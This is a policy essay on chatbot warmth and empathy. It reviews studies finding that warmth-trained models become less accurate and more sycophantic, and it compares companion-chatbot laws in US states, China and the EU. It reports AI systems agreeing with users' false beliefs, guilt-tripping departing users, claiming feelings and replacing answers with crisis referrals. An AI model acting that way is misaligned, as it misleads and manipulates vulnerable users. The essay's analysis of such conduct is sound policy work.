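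The extreme reply would probably get the best score for empathy, but it gives the worst advice. It omits the fact the user requested and suggests waiting when she should write today. It also claims a feeling without any basis for saying the model has it. A company that selected replies by their empathy score alone would tend to end up with replies like this.

All four prompts apply the same warmth to every message. Shi and colleagues also tried prompts that vary the tone. In their "guardrailed warmth" prompt, they tell the model to answer factual questions directly, to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings in one or two sentences before helping, and never to agree with an incorrect claim in order to be supportive. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 3.79 for empathy and 85.3% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 82.0% on that test under the minimal prompt and 81.1% under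 the extreme one.

The wording of such rules can have surprising effects. Another prompt called for warmth in emotional conversations but barred "unnecessary warmth" from factual answers. GPT-4o-mini's empathy score fell to 3.35, lower than under a prompt that prohibited emotional language altogether. Shi and colleagues think the model applied the restriction too broadly. Drafters should therefore describe the situations that call for warmth instead of banning "excessive" or "unnecessary" warmth.

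#### Matching empathy to the user's message

Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, try to measure whether the amount of empathy suits the message. They borrow from signalling theory, a branch of economics in which a signal is more credible if it costs more to send. They judge the "cost" of an empathic message by three features:

- **Emotional richness** is the strength of the emotional language. "I'm really sorry, that must feel overwhelming" has more of it than "Ok, I understand."
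- **Perspective-taking** means showing an understanding of the user's point of view, for example by saying why an exam tomorrow might make them anxious instead of only wishing them luck.
- **Contextual tailoring** means using details the user gave, such as "your mom's surgery" instead of "that situation".

They would rate the user's message on these features to estimate how much empathy the user wants, and rate the reply to measure how much the chatbot supplies. The reply's score is then:

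Appropriateness = 10 − |Demand − α × Supply|

The vertical bars mean that too much and too little empathy lower the score equally. The factor α is less than 1 because people rate a chatbot as less empathetic than a human for comparable words. If demand and supply are both 8 and α is 0.8, the chatbot's empathy counts as 6.4, and the reply scores 8.4. The chatbot would have to raise its supply to 10 to get a perfect score of 10.

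This correction is a poor basis for a code, because it would make the machine compensate for lower ratings by being more emotional than a human would be. Schwitzgebel and Sebo would recommend the opposite for a system that tends to evoke too much feeling. The formula may also underestimate demand from people who write little. "Husband died. How do I cancel his phone" contains no emotional words and hardly any detail, so it would score as low demand. Juan and colleagues had not yet tested the framework on real conversations when they published it.

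The three features are more useful for drafting a code than the formula. Mentioning the mother's surgery shows that the system has processed what the user wrote, without implying that it feels anything. A code could encourage tailoring and perspective-taking while limiting emotional richness.

### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that a warm tone can affect the substance of a model's answers as well as their style, which makes it harder to allow. They first released the experiment in 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

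Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer. They told GPT-4o to keep every fact, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, according to an earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

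The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tasks. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and agreement. A summary with the same title from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives a more dangerous example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

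Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an average effect of 6.99 points. In the most important test, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations did not seem to be enough to cause the warm models' additional errors.

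#### The reply

Shi and colleagues disagree. They think much of the loss comes from training a model on conversations unlike the test questions. To check this, they assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained two versions of each of three small models, one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites. If warmth were the cause, training on the original replies should have done much less damage.

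The original and warm replies changed accuracy by about the same amount. The table shows the change, in percentage points, on three of the tests that both teams used. Each cell gives the figure for the original replies first, then the warm ones.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
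| Medical questions | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Averaged over all nine comparisons, training on the original replies cost 6.3 points and training on the warm ones cost 5.9.

Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version of the examples had warm answers throughout, and the other had an "adaptive" tone, which was direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the losses in factual accuracy disappeared even with warm answers. However, many of the examples came from the practice sets of the same tests, which makes the result less reassuring.

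Warm training also lowered scores on an honesty test, which measures whether a model contradicts what it believes when a prompt pushes it to, for example by asking for an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax. After warm training on the second set of examples, honesty fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. The adaptive tone did better than the warm one on all three models. In a separate, preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded a model directly for empathy, and its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about six points. But prompting GPT-4o-mini to be extremely warm raised its honesty on this test from 12% to 51%, so warmth doesn't always reduce honesty.

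#### What remains in dispute

The two teams' control experiments gave conflicting results. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training on cold replies did little harm, while Shi and colleagues found that training on ordinary replies did as much harm as training on warm ones. One possible explanation is that Ibrahim and colleagues used larger models for the cold training, and small models may lose more abilities when retrained. Another is that cold replies aren't a neutral comparison, because a model that has learned to be brief and direct may do better on factual questions. Training large models on ordinary, cold and warm versions of the same conversations could help settle this.

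The teams' findings on sadness also differ. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to test questions, their warm models' factual accuracy changed little in most cases. Shi's team used different models and training data from the Oxford experiment, so their study was not a direct replication. Both teams tested models much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so their figures may not apply to current products.

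The disagreement shouldn't matter much to someone drafting a code, because neither team recommends the same warmth in every reply, and both found that a friendlier version of a model can be less accurate, whatever the cause. A code can therefore require a company to recheck accuracy whenever it retrains a model to sound warmer, including with sad users who hold false beliefs. The code shouldn't assume that a well-written prompt will solve the problem. In a test where users stated an opinion before asking a question, GPT-4o-mini chose the user's answer at least 89% of the time under every prompt that Shi and colleagues tried.

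### What people prefer

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan et al., 2026) examines why people often rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. It compares human and model replies to people seeking support on Reddit. In the first study, human replies received an average empathy rating of 3.71, while three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20.

The researchers identified ten tactics that people use to express empathy, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice, asking questions and disclosing a similar experience. They marked where each tactic appeared in 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones, and found that most AI replies followed one formula. The model may first say it is sorry. It then paraphrases the user's message, validates their feelings, and alternates advice and information with more reassurance. The formula matched 83–90%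 of AI replies and 40% of human replies in the first study, and 60–83% of AI replies and 6% of human replies in the second.

In the first study, models asked questions in only 1% to 11% of replies and never disclosed personal experiences. Humans in that study disclosed personal experiences in 17% of replies, and Reddit users in the second study did so in 68%.

These results partly support Curry and Cercas Curry. About nine in ten AI replies or more contained at least one validating statement, so the models can hardly have been judging whether each person's feelings were justified. Asking a question would often help with that judgement, but the models mostly don't ask any. People rated separate replies rather than a long relationship, so the ratings don't show that they would still like the formula after receiving it every night for a year.

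Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 people aged 20 to 25 in the United States, all with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, to design AI support for difficult situations. Each participant chose two of four situations: telling someone about a mental health problem, handling a conflict, learning to cope with emotions, and finding or preparing for professional care.

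Many of the participants' ideas involved other people. One participant had used AI to plan a difficult conversation, including which words might upset the other person and how to end it if necessary. Another wanted evidence that would help others recognise what she was experiencing. Liu and Ishfaq conclude that a chatbot should give users something they can use in their relationships and strengthen their own ability to cope. They also warn that a chatbot could discourage reciprocity, the give and take of support between people.

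The study can't show that young adults would rather have this help than comfort, because the scenarios specified which one the user wanted. In the disclosure scenario, for instance, the user turned to the chatbot "not to be comforted" but to work out what to say. The participants do show what less flattering support might look like. High ratings for a single reply are therefore weak evidence that it served the user well, so operators have another reason to ask users later whether a conversation helped.

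### Rules a drafter can use

The evidence supports a few rules specific enough to put in a code, although each has hard cases. A code may need to adjust these rules by role, because the right amount of warmth will differ between, for example, a tutor and a companion.

#### Validate a feeling without endorsing the belief behind it

Suppose a man writes that his sister hasn't replied for a week because she hates him. The system can say that a week of silence hurts, and that it doesn't know why she hasn't replied. It shouldn't agree that she hates him or call her cruel. Ibrahim and colleagues found warm models especially unreliable when an emotional user states a false belief, and this rule addresses that situation.

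The rule is harder to apply when the feeling makes sense only if the belief is true. If a user is terrified because he thinks his neighbours are controlling his thoughts, telling him "it makes sense that you're scared" could reinforce the delusion. Saying "that sounds frightening" acknowledges his distress without confirming its cause. The system can then encourage him to speak to a doctor or someone he trusts.

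Sometimes the user's belief is probably true. If the system offers the woman whose boss discriminates only sympathy, it responds to her anger but not to her legitimate complaint. The code should forbid the system from agreeing with a belief merely to comfort the user, but allow agreement based on evidence. Since the system has only her account, it could say that what she describes would be discrimination and explain how to complain.

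An AI doesn't need to say whether other beliefs are true. A widow who says her husband is watching over her, for example, hasn't asked for an opinion on the afterlife. For children, a legislature may prefer a simpler rule, such as New York's ban on flattering minors.

#### Acknowledge the feeling briefly, then answer the question

When a user asks for information, one or two sentences acknowledging their feelings are usually enough. In an emergency, the answer should come first. If a father is frantic because his baby has swallowed a battery, the system should tell him to get emergency help before it acknowledges his fear.

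The system also shouldn't offer comfort in place of an answer. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes gave crisis contacts instead of answering. A code could require the system to give the contacts along with the answer. It would need an exception for answers that could help someone hurt themselves, such as the lethal dose of a drug.

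The two-sentence limit makes no sense for someone who only wants to talk. A recently bereaved user may not have a question, and a system that moved quickly to practical advice would be following the formula that Gueorguieva and colleagues found. The system could instead ask what the user would like to talk about.

#### Never claim to feel

Bakir and McStay recommend that a system not pretend to have mental states or report subjective experiences in the first person. This rule need not make users feel less supported. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, the models never described personal experiences, yet people rated them as more empathic than the humans.

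Taken literally, the rule would ban "I'm sorry for your loss" and "happy to help". Most people understand these as courtesies, so a code could allow them. It should forbid claims that suggest a continuing inner life, such as "I missed you", "I was lonely last night" or "I love you".

Fiction needs an exception, since a character in a romance may have to say that she loves the hero. The exception is hard to apply to companion apps, where a story may continue for months and the user may stop treating it as fiction. A workable limit would require the app to let users leave the fiction at any time, and to suspend it when they sincerely ask whether the companion has feelings. Young children may be unable to tell the character from the machine, though Bakir and McStay note that children have always treated some objects as alive in play. A talking bear could reasonably say that it is hungry for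 honey, but not that it will be sad if the child goes to bed.

When a user sincerely asks whether an AI has feelings, rules shouldn't require it to say it is certain that it has none. Following Schwitzgebel and Sebo, it could explain that there is no good evidence that it feels anything and that experts disagree about whether such systems ever could. It should not use this uncertainty to seek sympathy.

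#### Never use guilt to prolong a conversation

A system should not tell a departing user that it will be lonely or that she is abandoning it. Banning only appeals to guilt would be too narrow, because in the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, curiosity kept people talking longer. The rule should cover any new inducement to stay after the user says she is leaving, except a check on her safety.

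Some users ask an AI to pressure them. A student might tell a study assistant not to let her stop before nine o'clock. If she wants to stop at half past eight, the assistant could remind her of the plan, because the goal is hers and she can cancel the arrangement. It still shouldn't say that she is letting it down.

The rule on goodbyes should also cover notifications sent between conversations. Otherwise, an app could follow the rule when a user leaves, then use the same guilt to bring him back by sending "I waited for you all morning" the next day.

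## What chatbot laws in the United States, China and the European Union require

Some of these rules are already law. Since 15 July 2026, companion services in China have had to let users leave without coaxing them to stay, and from 1 January 2027 a chatbot in New York may not suggest to a child that it has human emotions. The new laws apply to typed conversation as well as speech, so they cover the text-based companions that the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition leave out. In the United States and the EU the strictest duties protect only minors, while most of China's protect adults too.

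### The twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. (California and New York have since passed second, stricter laws for minors.)

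Most of the twelve cover chatbots that have human-like features and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which could include an assistant that stores nothing from one day to the next. All of these states except Hawaii exempt chatbots that serve business purposes or have a narrow function, such as a limited feature of a video game.

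**Disclosure.** All twelve laws require the provider to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. Some require the notice only at the start, and others require it again during long conversations. Washington also requires the provider to stop the bot from expressly telling any user that it is human, a rule that several other states apply only when the user is a minor.

**Minors.** All of these state laws except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties toward minors. Providers generally must take "reasonable measures" to block sexually explicit content, avoid rewarding continued use with points or prizes, and prevent emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. They may also have to give parents control over privacy settings and screen time. In most of these states, the duties apply once the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user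 is a minor.

**Crisis protocols.** All twelve laws require a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot in the state. Several also cover severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence towards others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation when the signs are severe or keep recurring. In Oregon, if a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving a helpline number, the provider must offer "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. Tobey and colleagues found no reference to clinical practice in the other ten laws, so a company there might try to comply with a simple list of phrases, which would miss someone who writes that her family would manage better without her.

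Several of the laws forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental-health professionals or providers of licensed care. At least eight other state laws, including those of Nevada, Utah and Illinois, deal only with mental-health chatbots. Colorado's law on companion chatbots extends the rule to other licensed professions, such as dietitians and attorneys. These rules mostly concern what a chatbot claims to be, so a companion chatbot that never calls itself a therapist could still spend an hour every night discussing a user's childhood trauma.

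The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, believes legislators are choosing some of the wrong targets. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends against warning labels, time limits, the "addiction" narrative and scapegoating sycophancy, though it supports rules on children's conversations about suicide. The objection to labels is reasonable, because many users already know they are talking to a machine and confide in it anyway. The objection to sycophancy rules is weaker, because a model that agrees with a distressed user's false belief can do harm even if the user isn't addicted to it.

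#### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on what the product can do, not on what the company sells it for. A homework helper could therefore qualify if a lonely student can chat with it about his evening and it remembers him the next day.

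The law firm ZwillGen first wrote that the definition is presumably meant to cover most general-purpose language models. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some of them, provided they can recall a user's past interactions. SB 243 exempts customer-service bots, certain video-game bots and stand-alone voice assistants.

For users of any age, SB 243 requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to maintain a protocol for suicide and self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. The law doesn't limit how affectionate a chatbot may be, or stop it from pleading with a user who wants to leave.

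Some of the law's early supporters turned against it for roughly that reason. According to Rogers (2026), child-safety advocates came to think that pressure from the technology industry had weakened the bill.

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which will replace SB 243's rules for minors from 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot to children, an operator must then assess the risk of severe psychological harm, among other dangers, and publish a child-safety policy. If it concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or else offer the child a direct route to a crisis line. The law sensibly requires more than a single automatic flag before this duty applies, since most such flags would be false alarms.

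The law also requires operators to turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations for children by default. With notifications off, a companion could not send a child a notification such as "I waited for you all morning" unless someone changed the setting.

#### Connecticut's "capable of" test

Connecticut forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Its list of these interactions is broader than those in the other states and includes offering mental-health services, with tightly defined exceptions. California also uses the word "capable", but only to define which products its law covers.

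A developer might train its model not to act as a therapist for children and still find in tests that it does so in one conversation in 100,000. If children had a million conversations with the bot each week, that would happen about ten times a week. Under a duty to take reasonable measures, the developer could defend itself by describing its training, filters and test results. In Connecticut, the same test results would be evidence that the bot is capable of the conduct and that the developer could foresee it.

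The main objection to the test is that a language model can produce almost any kind of text if someone pushes it hard enough, so a literal reading could exclude minors from nearly every general-purpose chatbot. A court might narrow the test by counting only what a chatbot does in ordinary use, and not what a teenager can get from it after an hour of trying. The test also gives companies a reason not to look for failures, although "reasonably foreseeable" would normally include whatever a careful company would have found.

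California considered a similar rule in AB 1064, a bill that would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child. Child-safety groups preferred it to SB 243 because it would have made companies show that a product was safe before children used it. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these tools altogether. His concern is reasonable for general assistants, but it applies less to a product like Tess, the X2 chatbot whose replies professionals approved in advance, because its developer can say with some confidence what it is capable of.

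### New York's twelve restricted features

New York's first companion law, from 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and to notify users that the companion isn't human, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

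The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A system doesn't need human-like features or memory to be covered, so the law includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts customer-service bots, systems that a business uses internally, and tools for research, efficiency or technical help. Tools for research or technical help are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, so a coding assistant that can also chat with a teenager about their weekend would probably be covered.

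An operator may not provide any of twelve "unsafe" features unless it has established that the user isn't a minor. Until it does, adults will also get a version without these features. The table lists the features in the statute's order, with an invented example of each.

| What the chatbot may not do with minors | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions, whether as a real or fictional character | "I missed you today" |
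| State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure | "As your best friend, I can tell you" |
| Frame what it writes as a personal opinion or emotional appeal, even when the user asks for one | "I like your second ending better" |
| Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | "Only a genius would ask that" |
| Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | Asking "Are you lonely tonight?" during algebra homework |
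| Use health or personal information from more than twelve hours ago or an earlier session | "Are your parents still fighting?" the next day |
| Deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Blaming a slow reply on having been asleep |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Depends on future regulations |
| Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Congratulating a child on skipping meals |
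| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults | "Let's keep this between us" |
| Optimise engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails | Continuing a dangerous game because the child is enjoying it |
| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Sexual role-play |

The disputes concern the features that make a chatbot friendly, since hardly anyone defends encouraging self-harm or secrecy. The ban on claiming emotions explicitly covers fictional characters, so it appears to rule out a talking bear that is hungry for honey. The rule on opinions is easier to follow than it first appears. If a user asks which of two endings is better, the chatbot could reply that the second explains why the hero left, without presenting this as its own taste.

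Under the statute, whether a statement is deceptive depends on its effect on minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. A chatbot's joke about having been asleep might therefore break the law even if most seventeen-year-olds would understand the joke.

#### The objection that the terms are vague

The statute does not define "flattery". An earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but legislators dropped this qualification (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a chatbot telling a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be encouragement or prohibited flattery. It might also break the rule on claiming emotions, since pride is one.

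The law applies to features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, and the Forum thinks it is unclear whether one unexpected sentence would breach it. This matters because the prompts Shi and colleagues tried suggest that developers can't reliably remove sycophancy by instructing a model to stop.

Business groups expect companies to respond by withdrawing useful products. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could lead them to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. It also sees a conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version, that students from poorer households would lose most because they use AI in place of a private tutor.

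The sponsors' memo describes a different kind of product, chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, exploiting the child's attachment and using guilt to extend the conversation. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

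The sponsors' reasons justify banning simulated sadness, but they don't require banning phrases like "good question". The attorney general may issue rules to carry out the law, and could use them to define flattery as undeserved praise of a child's work or agreement with something false. A chatbot tutor could then still praise a pupil's correct and elegant proof.

### China's Interim Measures

Five Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued their rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* translates their title as the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, while other translations use "anthropomorphic" instead of "human-like".

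The Measures cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" by simulating a human personality through text, images, audio or video. They exclude task-oriented applications such as customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research, according to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026). This definition is based on what a service offers, whereas California's is based on what a chatbot is capable of. It suits dedicated companion apps well but is harder to apply to a general assistant that someone uses for spreadsheets and also confides in.

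Providers may not induce emotional dependence in users of any age. According to the summary in *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. For example, a chatbot can't play a fifteen-year-old's girlfriend or a child's older brother. The ban on relatives seems to cover a ghostbot of a child's dead father, although neither summary mentions that case.

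Providers must detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a noticeable alert, such as a pop-up, stating that an AI generated the content. After two hours of continuous use, the provider must send a reminder of the time. The alert alone seems unlikely to help much, because someone who has stopped seeing her friends to talk to a companion chatbot probably knows that it is an AI.

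The rule on leaving is better. When a user asks to stop, the service must stop immediately, and the provider may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. This would cover both the guilt-inducing messages and the "one more thing" messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. An auditor could check compliance by asking to stop in a few hundred test conversations. An operator in China would still have to reconcile the rule with the duty to intervene when a user's goodbye sounds suicidal.

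#### When a companion closes

The Measures also require providers to notify users before ending a service, to let them copy their data and to provide a channel for appeals. They do not prescribe one closure procedure, so several large platforms that withdrew their companions during 2026 differed in how much notice they gave and whether users could still access their conversations and settings.

Yuan and colleagues studied how users reacted by analysing 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies on the social network RedNote. Some users tried to rebuild their companion on another service from saved conversations, but these did not necessarily bring back shared memories or the companion's familiar manner. A transcript doesn't contain the model that wrote the replies. The duty to provide data is still worthwhile, because users may want to keep the conversations, as people keep letters from relationships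 that have ended. A code could also require that users can export their companion's settings, which would give them a better chance of rebuilding it.

Some of the same users also disputed the official idea of a risky relationship and thought the restrictions disproportionate. The posts can't show how common these opinions are, because the researchers were studying how people interpreted the change, not how many agreed. The objection is still serious for any law that protects adults from dependence, because a widow who talks to her AI companion every evening, for example, may have considered the alternatives and decided that she prefers it.

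Officials and their supporters stress the effects on people who are less able to decide for themselves. Yang cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. Yang also mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which linked long-term companion use to more anxiety and depression, even though companions can ease loneliness. The link doesn't establish which came first. The government also aims to protect national security and the public interest, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

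### The EU's proposed KIDS Act

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, noted that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September would create one as part of a regulation to protect minors online. Its most prominent provisions limit children under 15 from opening social-media accounts by themselves, and Article 14 contains the rules on chatbots. These rules are not yet binding, because the European Parliament and the Council must first agree on a text and may change it.

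Article 14 would apply to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the distinction matters little legally, since providers of both have the same duties. Providers would have to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They could still offer emotional engagement, and even simulate a relationship to some extent, provided the way they did so did not make dependence likely. A regulator could act before a child became dependent.

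Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, and promises always to be there. When the child feels misunderstood, it encourages them to come back and talk. No single message is obviously harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of on people. New York's law would prohibit several of these messages individually, while the European test would consider the whole pattern. The pattern is closer to the harm that legislators fear, but it is much harder for a provider to measure before release.

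#### What counts as dependence

The main objection is that nobody can say when attachment becomes dependence. According to Roeingh, a child can use a chatbot regularly, confide in it and take comfort from it without obvious harm. Signs of trouble include a chatbot that acts hurt when the child says goodbye, claims that nobody could replace it, or draws the child away from friends and family. The same design may also affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. And a chatbot may simulate a relationship without calling itself a friend, by being consistently warm and agreeable.

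New York's S9051B lists outputs that might encourage dependence, without using that word. A regulator can look for these outputs in a transcript, but the list also covers harmless sentences. China bans inducing dependence and separately requires a response to signs of it. The EU proposal relies on a prediction about dependence and would need guidance on how to make one. That guidance could name observable signs, such as a child repeatedly cancelling plans in order to talk to the companion, or trying to use it less and failing. It could also require providers to test for these signs separately in younger and older children.

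Providers would have to assess these risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. This is awkward because a company with 40 employees and modest revenue could run a companion chatbot for a million teenagers, and dependence appears only after release. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how developers train their models, although training often causes excessive agreeableness.

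In addition, social networks, video-sharing platforms and games could not activate their built-in chatbots automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and would have to make opting out easy.

According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said when presenting the proposal that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, which would reduce the risk of children becoming emotionally dependent on them.

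Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, objects that the proposal adds to an already dense set of rules. The Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and the Commission has published more than 60 pages of guidelines on that duty. The forthcoming Digital Fairness Act should cover many of the same designs. The overlap may be smaller for companion apps, because an app in which each user talks privately to a machine doesn't obviously count as an online platform. A general duty of safety also doesn't settle whether a chatbot may tell a child that it missed her.

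### The laws compared

The table includes only the main duties. "Crisis protocol" means detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help.

| Law | Who is covered | What it bans or restricts | What companies must detect | Are adults protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the twelve state laws | Chatbots that can sustain a relationship; in five states, nearly any chatbot | Sexual content and manipulation for minors; in several states, posing as a therapist | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Notice and crisis protocol only |
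| California's SB 243, with SB 1119 from July 2027 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Sexual content for minors; later, memory and notifications for children by default | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Notice and crisis protocol only |
| Connecticut's law, from 2027 | Nearly any chatbot | Offering minors a bot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Notice and crisis protocol |
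| New York's S9051B, from January 2027 | Nearly any generative chatbot | Twelve features for minors, including simulated emotion and flattery | Nothing new; the 2025 law requires a crisis protocol | Notice and crisis protocol under the 2025 law |
| China's Interim Measures, since July 2026 | Services offering sustained emotional interaction | Inducing dependence and obstructing exit; virtual partners and relatives for minors | Distress, crises, excessive dependence and two hours of continuous use | Yes, apart from the bans specific to minors |
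| The EU's KIDS Act, proposed | Companions and general chatbots accessible to minors | Simulated relationships likely to create dependence; memory by default | Risks of dependence, before and after release | No |

The laws can differ greatly in how they protect adults. If a companion chatbot tells a forty-year-old man that it will be heartbroken when he logs off, a Chinese provider has probably broken a rule written for that situation. In California, SB 243 requires the provider to tell him that he is talking to an AI and to give him a helpline number if he mentions suicide. Any further protection would have to come from general consumer law.

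### Whether a chatbot may remember

Legislators in New York, California and Brussels have decided to limit what a chatbot remembers about a child, though their limits differ in ways that affect safety. The Commission explains in the KIDS Act's preamble that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. A companion that remembers yesterday's argument and a favourite song also feels much more like someone who knows the child.

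New York's rule bars a chatbot from using information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. If a boy mentions at eight in the morning that his grandmother has died, and stays in the same session, the chatbot may refer to her death until eight in the evening. If he closes the app and returns an hour later, it may have to respond as though he had never mentioned it, depending on what counts as a session, which the statute doesn't define. Brinsa points out that the rule limits how information is used but doesn't generally ban storing it, so the operator could keep the boy's message even when the chatbot couldn't use it to comfort him.

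The Future of Privacy Forum gives a more worrying example. A child mentions a peanut allergy, then asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be unable to use the earlier conversation to warn her, because the clause has no exception for safety. The clause covers only information acquired "from the user", so it might not cover an allergy that a parent entered in the child's settings. That wouldn't help a girl who had told the chatbot the night before that she wanted to die. S9051B leaves New York's 2025 law in force, and an operator could argue that its crisis protocol under that law permits it to consider her earlier messages, but writing a safety exception into the clause would have been safer.

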